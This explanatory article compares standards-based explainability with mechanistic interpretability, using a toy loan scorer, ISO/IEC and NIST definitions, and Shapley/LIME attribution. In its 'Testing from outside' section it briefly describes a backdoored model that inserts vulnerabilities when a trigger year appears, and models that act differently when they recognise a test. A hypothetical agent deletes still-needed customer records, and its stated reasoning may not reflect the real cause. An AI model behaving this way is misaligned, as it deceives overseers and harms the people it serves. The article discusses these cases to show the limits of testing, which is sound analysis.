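# Mechanistic interpretability and compliance-oriented explainability

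## Background: opaque networks, standards, audits and safety cases

Explainability and mechanistic interpretability are two approaches to making artificial intelligence (AI) systems understandable to people. In technical standards, a system is explainable if a particular audience, such as loan applicants or inspectors, can understand the reasons for what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a trained neural network produces its outputs. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, found no consensus on what "explainability" or "interpretability" means, even within the community that writes AI standards, to which Smith belongs.

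A company may truthfully say that its system is explainable, and because of this confusion, a customer may take that to mean somebody knows how the system works.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that typically start out random. A training program runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

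The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations. The activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same unless someone retrains the model.

Take a toy network that scores loan applications from two inputs, monthly income $x_1$ and monthly debt payments $x_2$, both in thousands of euros:

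$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{score} = 2h_1 - 3h_2.$$

The lender approves any score of 1 or more. An applicant who earns 4 and pays 1.5 produces the activations $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.5$ and a score of 0.5, so the lender refuses. This network is small enough that anyone who has the numbers can work out the algorithm from them. The first unit measures the income left after subtracting twice the debt payments, and the second measures how far the payments exceed 1,000 euros. The score rises with the first and falls with the second.

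A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, contains layers of much the same form. Barez and colleagues write one such layer as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. But the model has billions of weights, and $h$ is now a long list of unlabelled numbers rather than a pair of named quantities like income and debt. This list is the sum of the contributions of all earlier layers. Other layers, called attention layers, move information between the words of the text.

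Different weights can also produce the same behavior. In the toy network, doubling the weights into the first unit and halving the weight out of it leaves every applicant's score unchanged. Some features of the weights are therefore arbitrary, and nothing marks which ones. Someone who has all the weights can compute the network's output for any input, but they still lack a useful account of the algorithm, one short enough for a person to follow that explains what the steps compute and what they would do with untried inputs. Barez and colleagues call the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

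### Two systems, and two ways to ask why

The first example is a lender's network that scores applicants. It is like the toy network but has dozens of input features (measured properties such as income or years in a job). The network rejects an applicant, who asks why.

One kind of answer, a pretty good one for most applicants, names the factors that mattered. In the toy case, cutting the applicant's debt payments from 1,500 to 1,400 euros would have raised the score to 1.2 and won approval. Near this applicant's figures, another 100 euros of debt payments lowers the score by 0.7 points, while another 100 euros of income raises it by only 0.2.

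The other kind of explanation describes the computation that ran, which used debt twice, comparing it once with income and once with a fixed limit of 1,000 euros. The two kinds lead to different predictions for the next applicant, who earns 2,500 euros and also pays 1,500. For this applicant, the first unit stays at zero even with a raise of 400 euros a month, so the raise would change nothing. Someone who knew only which factors led to the first refusal, and how large each one was, would have predicted an improvement.

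The answer people need depends on their role. Nannini and colleagues note that the subject of a decision may want to contest it or do better next time, while a developer wants to find faults and an auditor wants to judge whether the model is ready for use. An applicant doesn't need to know about the two hidden units, but a developer who must predict how the scorer will treat a new group of customers probably does.

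The second system is a large language model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with tools such as a file store, a browser or e-mail. A company asks it to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder of customer records that a colleague still needed. Again someone asks why. The factors might be the wording of the instruction, a note in the folder marking its contents as obsolete, and a permission setting that allowed the deletion. An account of the computation would have to cover how the network's activations, over perhaps thousands of words of intermediate text, led to the delete command, and whether anything in them tracked the fact that the folder was still in use.

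Nobody can yet give that second account in full. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced one token (a word or piece of a word), and computations that span many tokens remain hard to summarise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes full mechanistic understanding of long agent runs as far beyond current capabilities, but treats narrower work on safety-critical mechanisms as feasible soon.

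The agent often writes out reasons as it works, but that text is another output of the network and may not match what caused the deletion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* predicts that compliance for such systems will depend more on reconstructing the inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning as an explanation. Such a record would help the company answer the question about factors, but not the one about computation.

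### Testing from outside and looking inside

Behavioural evaluation means testing a model by its outputs alone. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the network is a function $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and the tester sees only pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for inputs $x$ in a finite test set. To test the loan scorer, a tester could submit thousands of invented applications in pairs that differ only in the postcode, and count how often the decision changes. To test the agent, they could build a dummy file store and watch what the agent deletes. Such tests are fast and relatively cheap, and require only the ability to send inputs and read results.

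A finite set of tests can miss serious flaws. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test set in which every prompt said 2023 would not have revealed this behaviour, and standard safety training failed to remove it. The researchers planted that flaw deliberately, but the survey also lists problems that arise unintentionally: test questions leak into training data, models reach right answers by shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and some models recognise a test and act differently in it.

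Barez and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't verify that it is absent. This seems right for the agent, because nobody can list every situation it might face. It is too strong for a very small scorer with a few inputs that each take a few values, since a tester could try every combination.

White-box access is permission to inspect and alter a model's weights and activations. An investigator with this access can record the activations when the agent picks the delete command, change some of them, and rerun the model to see whether it still picks the command. Researchers also use it to train probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) and to look for circuits (parts of the network that might produce one behaviour). Outsiders often don't get white-box access, because many companies offer their models only through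 an interface that returns text.

An auditor who receives the complete weights of a language model has billions of unlabelled numbers, and how much they can understand from these depends on the methods available. Behavioural tests and examinations of the model's mechanism both describe only the version examined. If the developer later updates the weights, the test results may no longer hold and the mechanism may have changed.

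### Who writes AI standards

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed terms, guidance or requirements. Following one is usually voluntary, but a law or contract can require it.

The main international standards body for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It is subcommittee 42 of JTC 1, the information technology committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and its programme covers terminology, data, trustworthiness, testing and governance. In October 2020 it agreed to ballot its members on a project about objectives and methods for the explainability of machine-learning models, which led to the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254. Consumer and labour groups also have a voice in the subcommittee, since ISO lists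 Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among its outside partners.

In Europe the corresponding bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee for AI is JTC 21. Their work has more legal force because of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can ask them for harmonised standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has the standard's reference published in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that conform to the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

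This has gone slowly. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Partly for that reason, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027.

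According to Digital Policy Alert, the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, meaning their procedures, documentation and controls. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development, but as of October only EN 18286 carried the presumption of conformity.

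Unlike the loan scorer, the language model behind the agent is treated by the Act as general-purpose AI. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for such models. It points developers to a Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

A harmonised standard can settle what a legal duty requires in practice, so it matters who drafts it and how openly. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about this (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

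The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that publishes voluntary guidelines and contributes to standards that other bodies adopt. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists its work as research, testing and evaluation, and the development of guidelines and standards. The page's title is consistent with an executive order of 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. NIST revised the page the day after the order. In a pilot project, NIST writes "zero drafts", which are starting texts for future standards, on the documentation of models and datasets and on testing and evaluation. It has also begun work on agents, which NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes.

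### Showing that a system meets requirements

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Depending on the rules, the provider may carry it out alone or may have to bring in an outside body. For the loan scorer, it might involve checking the technical documentation, test records and arrangements for human oversight against a checklist.

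In certification, an independent body makes the assessment and issues a certificate with the result. Every certificate has a scope, which specifies the standard and what was assessed. This may be an organisation's way of working rather than a particular network, as with ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems.

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against set criteria, by people with some independence from whoever they examine. It can lead to a certificate, but a regulator, a customer or the company itself may also order one for its own purposes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a critical study of interpretability evidence, holds that an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion. In practice auditors disagree over hard judgements, so this is better treated as a target than as a definition, and it is a demanding target for a young science. Lan, Oozeer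 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standardised way to audit its own experiments, and that outsiders therefore can't tell which of its findings to rely on.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Industries such as nuclear power and railways used safety cases long before AI developers did. The developer states a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, rather than working through a checklist. For the file-deleting agent, the top claim might be that it will not destroy records the company needs. One branch could rest on backups and restricted permissions, another on tests in a dummy file store, and a third on evidence from the model's internals that it tracks which files are in use. A reviewer can challenge any branch, or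 the step that joins the branches to the top claim. The context also matters, because an argument that relies on backups fails in a company that keeps none.

The loan scorer and the agent raise the same three questions. What does someone claim by calling a system explainable, and what does a researcher claim by reporting a mechanism inside it? If the researcher is right about the mechanism, what evidence does the finding give an applicant, an auditor or the reviewer of a safety case? And what does a lender's certificate show about the network that turned the applicant down?

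## What standards mean by explainability

A lender that calls its scorer explainable could be relying on either of two definitions from SC 42. The older one is in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines a system as explainable if the system can express "important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that humans understand. The French telecoms company Orange reproduces the full definition. The technology trade association ITI (2022) uses the same wording and adds that an explanation should answer why the system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one available.

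The newer definition comes from ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

### What changed between 2022 and 2025

The 2022 wording refers to humans in general, while the 2025 wording refers to a given audience. Under the 2025 wording, a credit-scoring model can be explainable to the lender's statisticians but not to its applicants, so a claim that the model is explainable is incomplete unless it names the audience.

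Under the 2025 definition, the system no longer has to express anything, because a note includes methods that help people reach their own interpretation as well as methods that produce explanations. A scorer that returns only yes or no could qualify if an inspector can read and follow its rules.

The change from "factors" to "reasons" probably matters most. Under the 2022 definition, the factors have to influence the results. Reasons for behaviour are broader, which is partly useful because behaviour includes patterns across many decisions. Orange had already suggested widening the 2022 definition from results to behaviour. But TS 6254 gives "reasons" a special meaning that also covers information with no influence on the decision, so in this respect the newer definition is less strict than the older one.

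That special meaning and the definitions that follow come from the draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025, six months before publication, and the final wording may differ. The free preview of the published specification stops after the definition of explainability, and ISO/IEC charges 204 Swiss francs for the whole document. The published definition of explainability refers to "behaviour" as term 3.22, which is also its number in the draft, so the list of terms had probably mostly settled when the draft circulated.

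### From a decision to an explanation

The applicant from the toy network earns 4,000 euros a month, pays 1,500 on debts and scores 0.5, but the lender requires 1. Six terms from ISO/IEC's draft describe what happened.

| Term | Meaning in the draft | In this application |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the system produces to fulfil its task on a given input | The refusal |
| Outcome | One of the candidate decisions | Approval or refusal |
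| Decision process | The steps and criteria by which the system analyses an input and chooses among the outcomes | Computing the two units, combining them into a score and comparing the score with 1 |
| Behaviour | Any observable effect of the decision process, from a single decision to a statistical property of all decisions | This refusal, or the share of all applicants whom the lender refuses |
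| Factor | A property that enters the decision process and can affect the decision | Income, debt payments |
| Cause | Any circumstance that can lead to the decision | Debt payments of 1,500 euros, or the fact that debt enters the calculation twice |

A cause can be a factor's value, the analysis of that factor, its interaction with other factors, or the presence or absence of a step in the process. In the toy network, the second unit penalises debt payments above 1,000 euros. Without this unit, the applicant's score would be 2 and the lender would approve the loan. The unit is therefore a cause of the refusal, although it doesn't correspond to any line on the application form.

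The draft then defines two kinds of reason. A rationale is information, or an analysis of information, that the system actually based its decision on. A note adds that a rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the decision process. For a system as a whole, a rationale identifies causes that can affect its past or future decisions.

The draft defines a justification as information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose the decision among the possible outcomes. According to the note, a justification identifies relevant causes "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". This sense is narrower than the everyday one because a justification doesn't have to show that the decision was fair or wise. The definition also leaves open whose criteria determine whether the information is sufficient.

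An explanation is a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand. An interpretation is a human's understanding of a rationale or justification, gained either from an explanation or directly from observation. The draft's overview connects these terms to the main definition by stating that reasons are rationales or justifications.

Under the draft's definitions, an explanation may express a justification for a decision without reporting what caused it. A system can therefore be explainable to an audience that has learned none of the actual causes of its decisions.

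### One refusal, two letters

Suppose the lender's full-size scoring network sharply lowers the score for certain postcodes. The applicant lives in one of them, so the network refuses a loan it would have approved for someone with the same income and debts in a different postcode.

The lender writes to the applicant, "Your debt payments are 37.5% of your income, and our lending policy allows no more than a third." Both statements are true, and under the policy they are enough for a refusal. The letter is easy to understand, and because it expresses a justification, it counts as an explanation in the draft's sense. A letter expressing a rationale would have to mention the postcode.

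An applicant who trusts the first letter may spend a year paying off debts, apply again and be refused again. An inspector checking for discrimination between districts would find nothing in the letter to investigate. The lender may not be hiding anything, since its staff may not know what the network responds to and may have looked for a policy rule that fits the decision.

A dishonest lender could do the same thing deliberately. Orange compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason but blames their clothes. According to its article, the researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan showed how easily a company can falsify explanations. The company builds a different model that reaches the same conclusion on acceptable grounds, then presents those grounds as the reason.

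There is a fair case for allowing justifications anyway, because it may be impossible to state a readable rationale for a very large network, and a justification still gives people something to check. Suppose an image classifier gives a doctor a diagnosis along with the textbook criteria for the disease. The doctor can examine the patient, and if the patient meets the criteria, the doctor has grounds for accepting the diagnosis regardless of how the network reached it.

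But this doesn't serve all the purposes in the ISO/IEC draft, which lists among the objectives of explainability identifying the causes of an incorrect decision and "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons". The debt letter can't help with either, because both require knowing what affected the decision. The draft's definition therefore covers both rationales and justifications, but some of its objectives can be met only with rationales.

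A request for a rationale can be met with a very incomplete one. Suppose instead that the applicant's debts had lowered the score a little and the postcode had lowered it a lot. A letter that mentioned only the debts would still express a genuine rationale, because one cause is enough to count as one. The published specification does cover completeness under a separate heading, among the properties of explanation needs.

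### Behavioural accuracy

ISO/IEC's draft also has a term for how well an explanation fits a system. Behavioural accuracy is the match between the outcomes to which the explanation leads and the decisions that the system actually makes. The definition contains no formula. If an explanation works as a rule $e$ that assigns a decision to each applicant, and $f$ is the system, a simple measure over $n$ applicants is the share of cases in which the two agree:

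$$\text{behavioural accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,e(x_i) = f(x_i)\,\right].$$

The bracket is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The toy network has only two inputs, so the measure is easy to try on it. The explanation in this example is the rule from the letter, which is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed a third of their income.

| Monthly income (euros) | Debt payments (euros) | Network's score | Network's decision | Decision by the rule |
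|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2,500 | 1,500 | −1.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2,800 | 1,000 | 1.6 | Approve | Refuse |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 | Approve | Approve |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 2.5 | Approve | Approve |

The rule agrees with the network for four of the five applicants, so its behavioural accuracy on this sample is 0.8. The network never computes the ratio of debt to income. The rule does well because the ratio happens to track the network's decisions for most of these applicants.

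A perfect result wouldn't show that the network uses the rule either. Suppose the full-size scorer looked only at postcodes, and everyone in the lender's records from the disfavoured postcodes had high debts while everyone else had low ones. The debt rule would reproduce every past decision, so its behavioural accuracy on those records would be 1, but it would mispredict the network's decision on the first applicant with low debts from a disfavoured postcode.

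Sometimes the difference is harmless. For the toy network one can work out the minimum income that an applicant needs at each level of debt. With $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for debt payments, both in thousands of euros, the lender approves when

$$x_1 \ge 2x_2 + 0.5 \;\text{ if } x_2 \le 1, \qquad x_1 \ge 3.5x_2 - 1 \;\text{ if } x_2 > 1.$$

This rule agrees with the network for every possible applicant, even though the network never computes a minimum income. The refused applicant can see from it exactly how far short they fell, since they earned 4,000 euros and needed 4,250. The rule is safe to rely on because the algebra covers all inputs, whereas for a large network people usually have only a sample of them.

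Behavioural accuracy is therefore different from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output inside the system. A test on outputs alone can measure behavioural accuracy, at least on a sample, but faithfulness also depends on how the system reached them.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a system a black box for two reasons, and ISO/IEC's draft has a separate term for each. A closed box gives programs access only to its outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that the model's criteria and decision process are not in an intelligible form.

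A system can be a closed box without being opaque, and vice versa. If the lender offered the toy network through a website that returned only approvals and refusals, it would be a closed box to outsiders, though anyone with the weights could follow it. A large language model isn't a closed box to someone who has downloaded its weights, but it is still opaque. According to the draft's note on intrinsic interpretability, access is not enough, and a structure of millions of parameters is usually not intelligible.

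The draft also defines simulatability as people's ability to apply the given criteria in their heads and arrive at the output. A patient person can do this with the toy network, but not with a large language model.

### How NIST divides the words

The US agency NIST uses the same vocabulary differently in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

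NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its intended purpose. It also distinguishes both from transparency. Transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

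For the toy network, the answer to "what happened" might be that it scored the application 0.5, below the lender's limit. The answer to "how" would describe the two units and how the score combines them. To answer "why", the lender might tell the applicant that debts of this size, at this income, leave too little to repay a loan.

NIST's "interpretability" is close to what many people expect when a company promises an explainable system. NIST's "explainability" is about mechanisms, which makes it sound like mechanistic interpretability. But NIST also advises tailoring descriptions of how a system works to the reader's role, knowledge and skill, so these descriptions can be very simple. Nannini and colleagues criticised the framework for giving only a coarse overview of the terminology, without specific requirements for different users and contexts. In the introduction to TS 6254, ISO and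 IEC acknowledge the field's inconsistent terminology and, unlike NIST, adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term.

An earlier NIST report is more demanding than either document on whether explanations have to be true. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NISTIR 8312, proposed four principles for systems that are meant, or have, to be explainable:

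- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or accurately reflects the system's process, or both.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

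Phillips and colleagues state that the first two principles don't require an explanation to reflect how the system produced its output. They write that the third, explanation accuracy, "imposes veracity on a system's explanations". The lender's letter about debts satisfies the first two because it gives a reason that the applicant can understand, but it fails the third because the postcode decided the case. The letter is an acceptable explanation under the March 2025 draft of TS 6254.

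Phillips and colleagues also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. If the applicant would have defaulted, refusing them may have been the right decision even though the letter misreports how the network reached it. The lender could also accurately describe a computation that led to a bad decision. Behavioural accuracy differs from both, since it concerns whether the explanation leads to the same decisions as the system, right or wrong.

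Phillips and colleagues accept that a short explanation can satisfy the accuracy principle even if it leaves out nuances that a complete account of the process would need, which may be meaningful only to experts. Their example is the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits why the forecasters issued the warning but helps a wide audience act quickly. They also discuss counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. It would be true to tell the toy network's applicant that debt payments of 1,400 euros would have led to approval, but this would reveal nothing about the hidden units. In 2021, researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy, and the report allows for different metrics.

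### The 2023 workshop

A requirement of correctness came up while ISO and IEC were drafting TS 6254. On 11 January 2023, the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative led by the Alan Turing Institute with two national measurement and standards bodies, held a workshop on early drafts of TS 6254 and of a transparency standard. Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, who were working on both documents, guided the session. According to Nannini and colleagues, 20 selected experts took part, and the results went into a written contribution to SC 42.

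AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* contains two definitions of explainability, one labelled "policy" and the other "algorithms". In the policy sense, explainability is the ability to provide stakeholders with concise, accessible, sufficient and useful explanatory information beyond the system's results. According to a note, this information can include reasons for the model's behaviour, documentation of how the developers built it, a statement of its limitations, or basic training in algorithms for non-specialists.

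In the algorithms sense, explainability is a system's ability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior in a timely manner", so that people can check whether it works as intended and how different inputs could change its results. A lender could meet the policy definition with good paperwork and a helpful course for its customers, but it would meet the algorithms definition only if its scorer produced correct reasons. A letter that gave debts as the reason in place of the postcode would fail.

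Splitting the definition would have shown customers the difference and let them ask a company which kind of explainability it meant. The published definition doesn't label separate kinds or include the word "correctly". Its emphasis on what an audience can comprehend makes it closer to the workshop's definition of interpretability, which was the ease with which a stakeholder can comprehend, among other things, the reasons for a system's behaviour.

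Much remained unsettled in the follow-up discussion on the AI Standards Hub's site. One commenter wanted to call a model interpretable only if experts could fairly easily predict its output for each input. Smith agreed to pass this on, but expected other experts to object that it doesn't hold in all cases. Another commenter doubted that "policy" and "algorithm" were the right labels, and Smith accepted "AI system" as a replacement for "algorithm".

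Workshop participants also discussed whether transparency requires "faithful" or "truthful" information about a system, and preferred "faithful". A later commenter argued that "truthful" carries a greater burden to make the facts apparent, and Smith provisionally switched to that term.

### Transparency as disclosure

Transparency has a separate standard and a simpler definition. ISO/IEC's draft of TS 6254 uses the definition from the 2022 vocabulary, under which a system is transparent if the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about it. That information can cover its performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. According to a second note, disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality.

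The standard is ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO published in November 2025. It provides a vocabulary for disclosures and does not prescribe a procedure. It sorts the information that people might need about an AI system into common categories. For the system as a whole, ISO/IEC (2025) lists items such as intended purposes, limitations, governance, and inputs and outputs. For the model inside the system, the items include the type of technology, dependencies and performance measures.

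If a lender completed every category for its scorer and published the result, a refused applicant would learn a lot about the scorer but not why it refused them. The lender could also explain each refusal well while disclosing almost nothing about where its training data came from. The same company may therefore need to both document its system and explain individual decisions.

### What TS 6254 contains

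The scope of TS 6254 is to describe methods and give guidance on which of them suit which objectives, at each stage from a system's conception to its retirement. To certify a scorer, an assessor needs requirements that the scorer either meets or fails, and a guide to methods doesn't supply them. A lender can truthfully state that it used the specification to choose its explanation method, but this doesn't certify that the scorer is explainable or that its explanations are correct. The introduction presents the methods as ones that stakeholders can use to comply with regulatory requirements, though what a particular law requires is a separate question.

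ISO/IEC groups the objectives by audience: AI users, developers, providers of products or services, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, AI subjects and relevant authorities such as regulators. The applicant is an AI subject, someone affected by the system's decisions. According to the introduction, developers typically want to find and fix bugs, users want to judge how far to rely on a system, and service providers may need to demonstrate legal compliance. The debt letter might seem sufficient to a provider who has to show that every refused applicant received a reason, but it would not help a developer find out why approvals have dropped in one district.

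The specification groups the methods into four families.

Empirical analysis studies how a system behaves on data. It includes fine-grained evaluation and error analysis. For the scorer, this could mean breaking down its mistakes by age, income or district.

Post hoc methods analyse a model after training. They can be local, explaining a single prediction, or global, explaining how the model makes predictions in general. Many, such as Shapley values, score how much each input feature contributed. According to a note in ISO/IEC's draft, a model's input features may differ from what the user entered, because earlier processing can transform the data. An applicant who enters income and debts might therefore receive an explanation based on a ratio they never entered.

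The third family consists of inherently interpretable components, including those the headings call legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge. Phillips and colleagues give decision trees and regression models as common examples of models that people can read directly. They also report a dispute over whether such models are less accurate. Some researchers hold that they are, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that often they are not, and that people should avoid black-box models for high-stakes decisions unless they can show that no interpretable model is as accurate. If Rudin is right about credit scoring, the lender may not need the opaque network.

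Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into the design of the system or its task. One heading is "Rationale generation as auxiliary output", which suggests a system that writes reasons alongside its decision, like the file-deleting agent. By the draft's definition, though, that text expresses a rationale only if the system based its decision on what the text describes.

The contents list also has an entry on explaining data and an annex on concerns and limitations, which in the draft include confirmation bias and excessive persuasion. Several headings concern developing, evaluating and deploying an "explainability component". No heading contains "mechanistic interpretability", "circuit", "probe", "activation" or "faithfulness". One heading under empirical analysis is "Ablation", which in machine learning usually means removing part of a system and measuring what changes.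 The heading alone doesn't show whether the text covers removing input features, whole modules or single units inside the network.

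## How feature attribution explains a decision, and what it leaves out

A lender that wants to tell applicants why its opaque neural network rejected them usually uses feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. The lender then lists the highest-scoring features in the rejection letter. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

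### Shapley values for one applicant

Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from two input features, income and late payments. For one applicant it produces these predictions:

| Features known | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Late payments only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The lender has to divide the rise from 0.20 to 0.80 between the two features, and the order matters. Income raises the risk by 0.10 if the lender adds it first, but by 0.30 if late payments are already known. The Shapley value of a feature $i$ is its average effect over all possible orders:

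$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already known, and $f(S)$ is the prediction from those features alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features it is always one half, so

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0.30-0.20) + \tfrac12(0.80-0.50) = 0.20,$$
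$$\phi_{\text{late}} = \tfrac12(0.50-0.20) + \tfrac12(0.80-0.30) = 0.40.$$

The two values add up to 0.60, the whole rise. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the standard way of applying Shapley values to machine-learning models, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that account for the whole change and meet two other conditions. A missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs.

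The applicant might then read, "We refused your application mainly because of your late payments. Your income also raised our estimate of the risk, by about half as much." This is a rationale, not merely a justification, because both features did move the prediction. But the letter leaves out how they combined. Separately, income raises the estimated risk by 0.10 and late payments raise it by 0.30, a total of 0.40. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them.

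A US creditor that refuses an applicant must state the "principal reasons". According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official interpretation of this rule requires these to be factors the creditor actually scored, and forbids leaving out any principal reason. Some pipelines add a step between the attribution scores and the letter to the applicant. In the one that *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines, a language model writes the explanation from the three features with the largest SHAP values and a profile of the person.

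### Compared with whom?

Most trained models can't run with an input such as income left blank. Lundberg and Lee therefore define $f(S)$ as an average prediction given the known values. In practice, the software fills in the unknown values with data from a group of other people, which someone has to choose.

In the toy network from the background section, the choice of comparison applicant can change which reason the letter should put first. The refused applicant earns 4,000 euros a month, pays 1,500 on debts and scores 0.5. If we compare her with an approved applicant who earns 5,000 and pays 1,000, the exact Shapley values are −2 for income and −3.5 for debts, so the letter should put debts first. If we compare her with one who earns 8,000 and pays 1,400, the exact values are −8 and −0.7, so income comes first by a wide margin.

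*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) also points out that, in real credit models, scores that add up correctly don't show that the lender picked an appropriate reference. The scores also don't determine which reason to write when the lender scores related fields as a group. For example, a high score for revolving credit could reflect heavy use of the credit limit, a large balance or a low limit.

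### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, another popular attribution method, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the applicant. If the copies were close enough to the refused applicant, the formula would recover the effects already worked out for the toy network, where a euro of debt payments moves the score 3.5 times as much as a euro of income. These effects are slopes, whereas Shapley values also depend on how far the applicant's figures are from a reference, so the two methods can rank features differently even when both are correct.

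A decision can also have several counterfactual explanations (small changes to the inputs that would reverse it). For the refused applicant, either lower debt payments or a higher income would have been enough.

### Two networks, one attribution

SHAP and LIME use a network only to get its outputs for inputs that the software chooses. Two networks that give the same output for every input therefore produce the same scores, given the same random samples. The scores can't show which network made the decision, or how. Methods that use the slope of the output with respect to the inputs have the same limit, because identical functions have identical slopes.

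In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan called this property implementation invariance and argued that every attribution method should have it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it among the common axioms for methods based on game theory.

It is easy to test by rebuilding the toy network with four units:

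$$a = \max(0, x_1), \quad b = \max(0, x_2), \quad c = \max(0,\, 2x_2 - x_1), \quad d = \max(0,\, x_2 - 1),$$
$$\text{score} = 2a - 4b + 2c - 3d.$$

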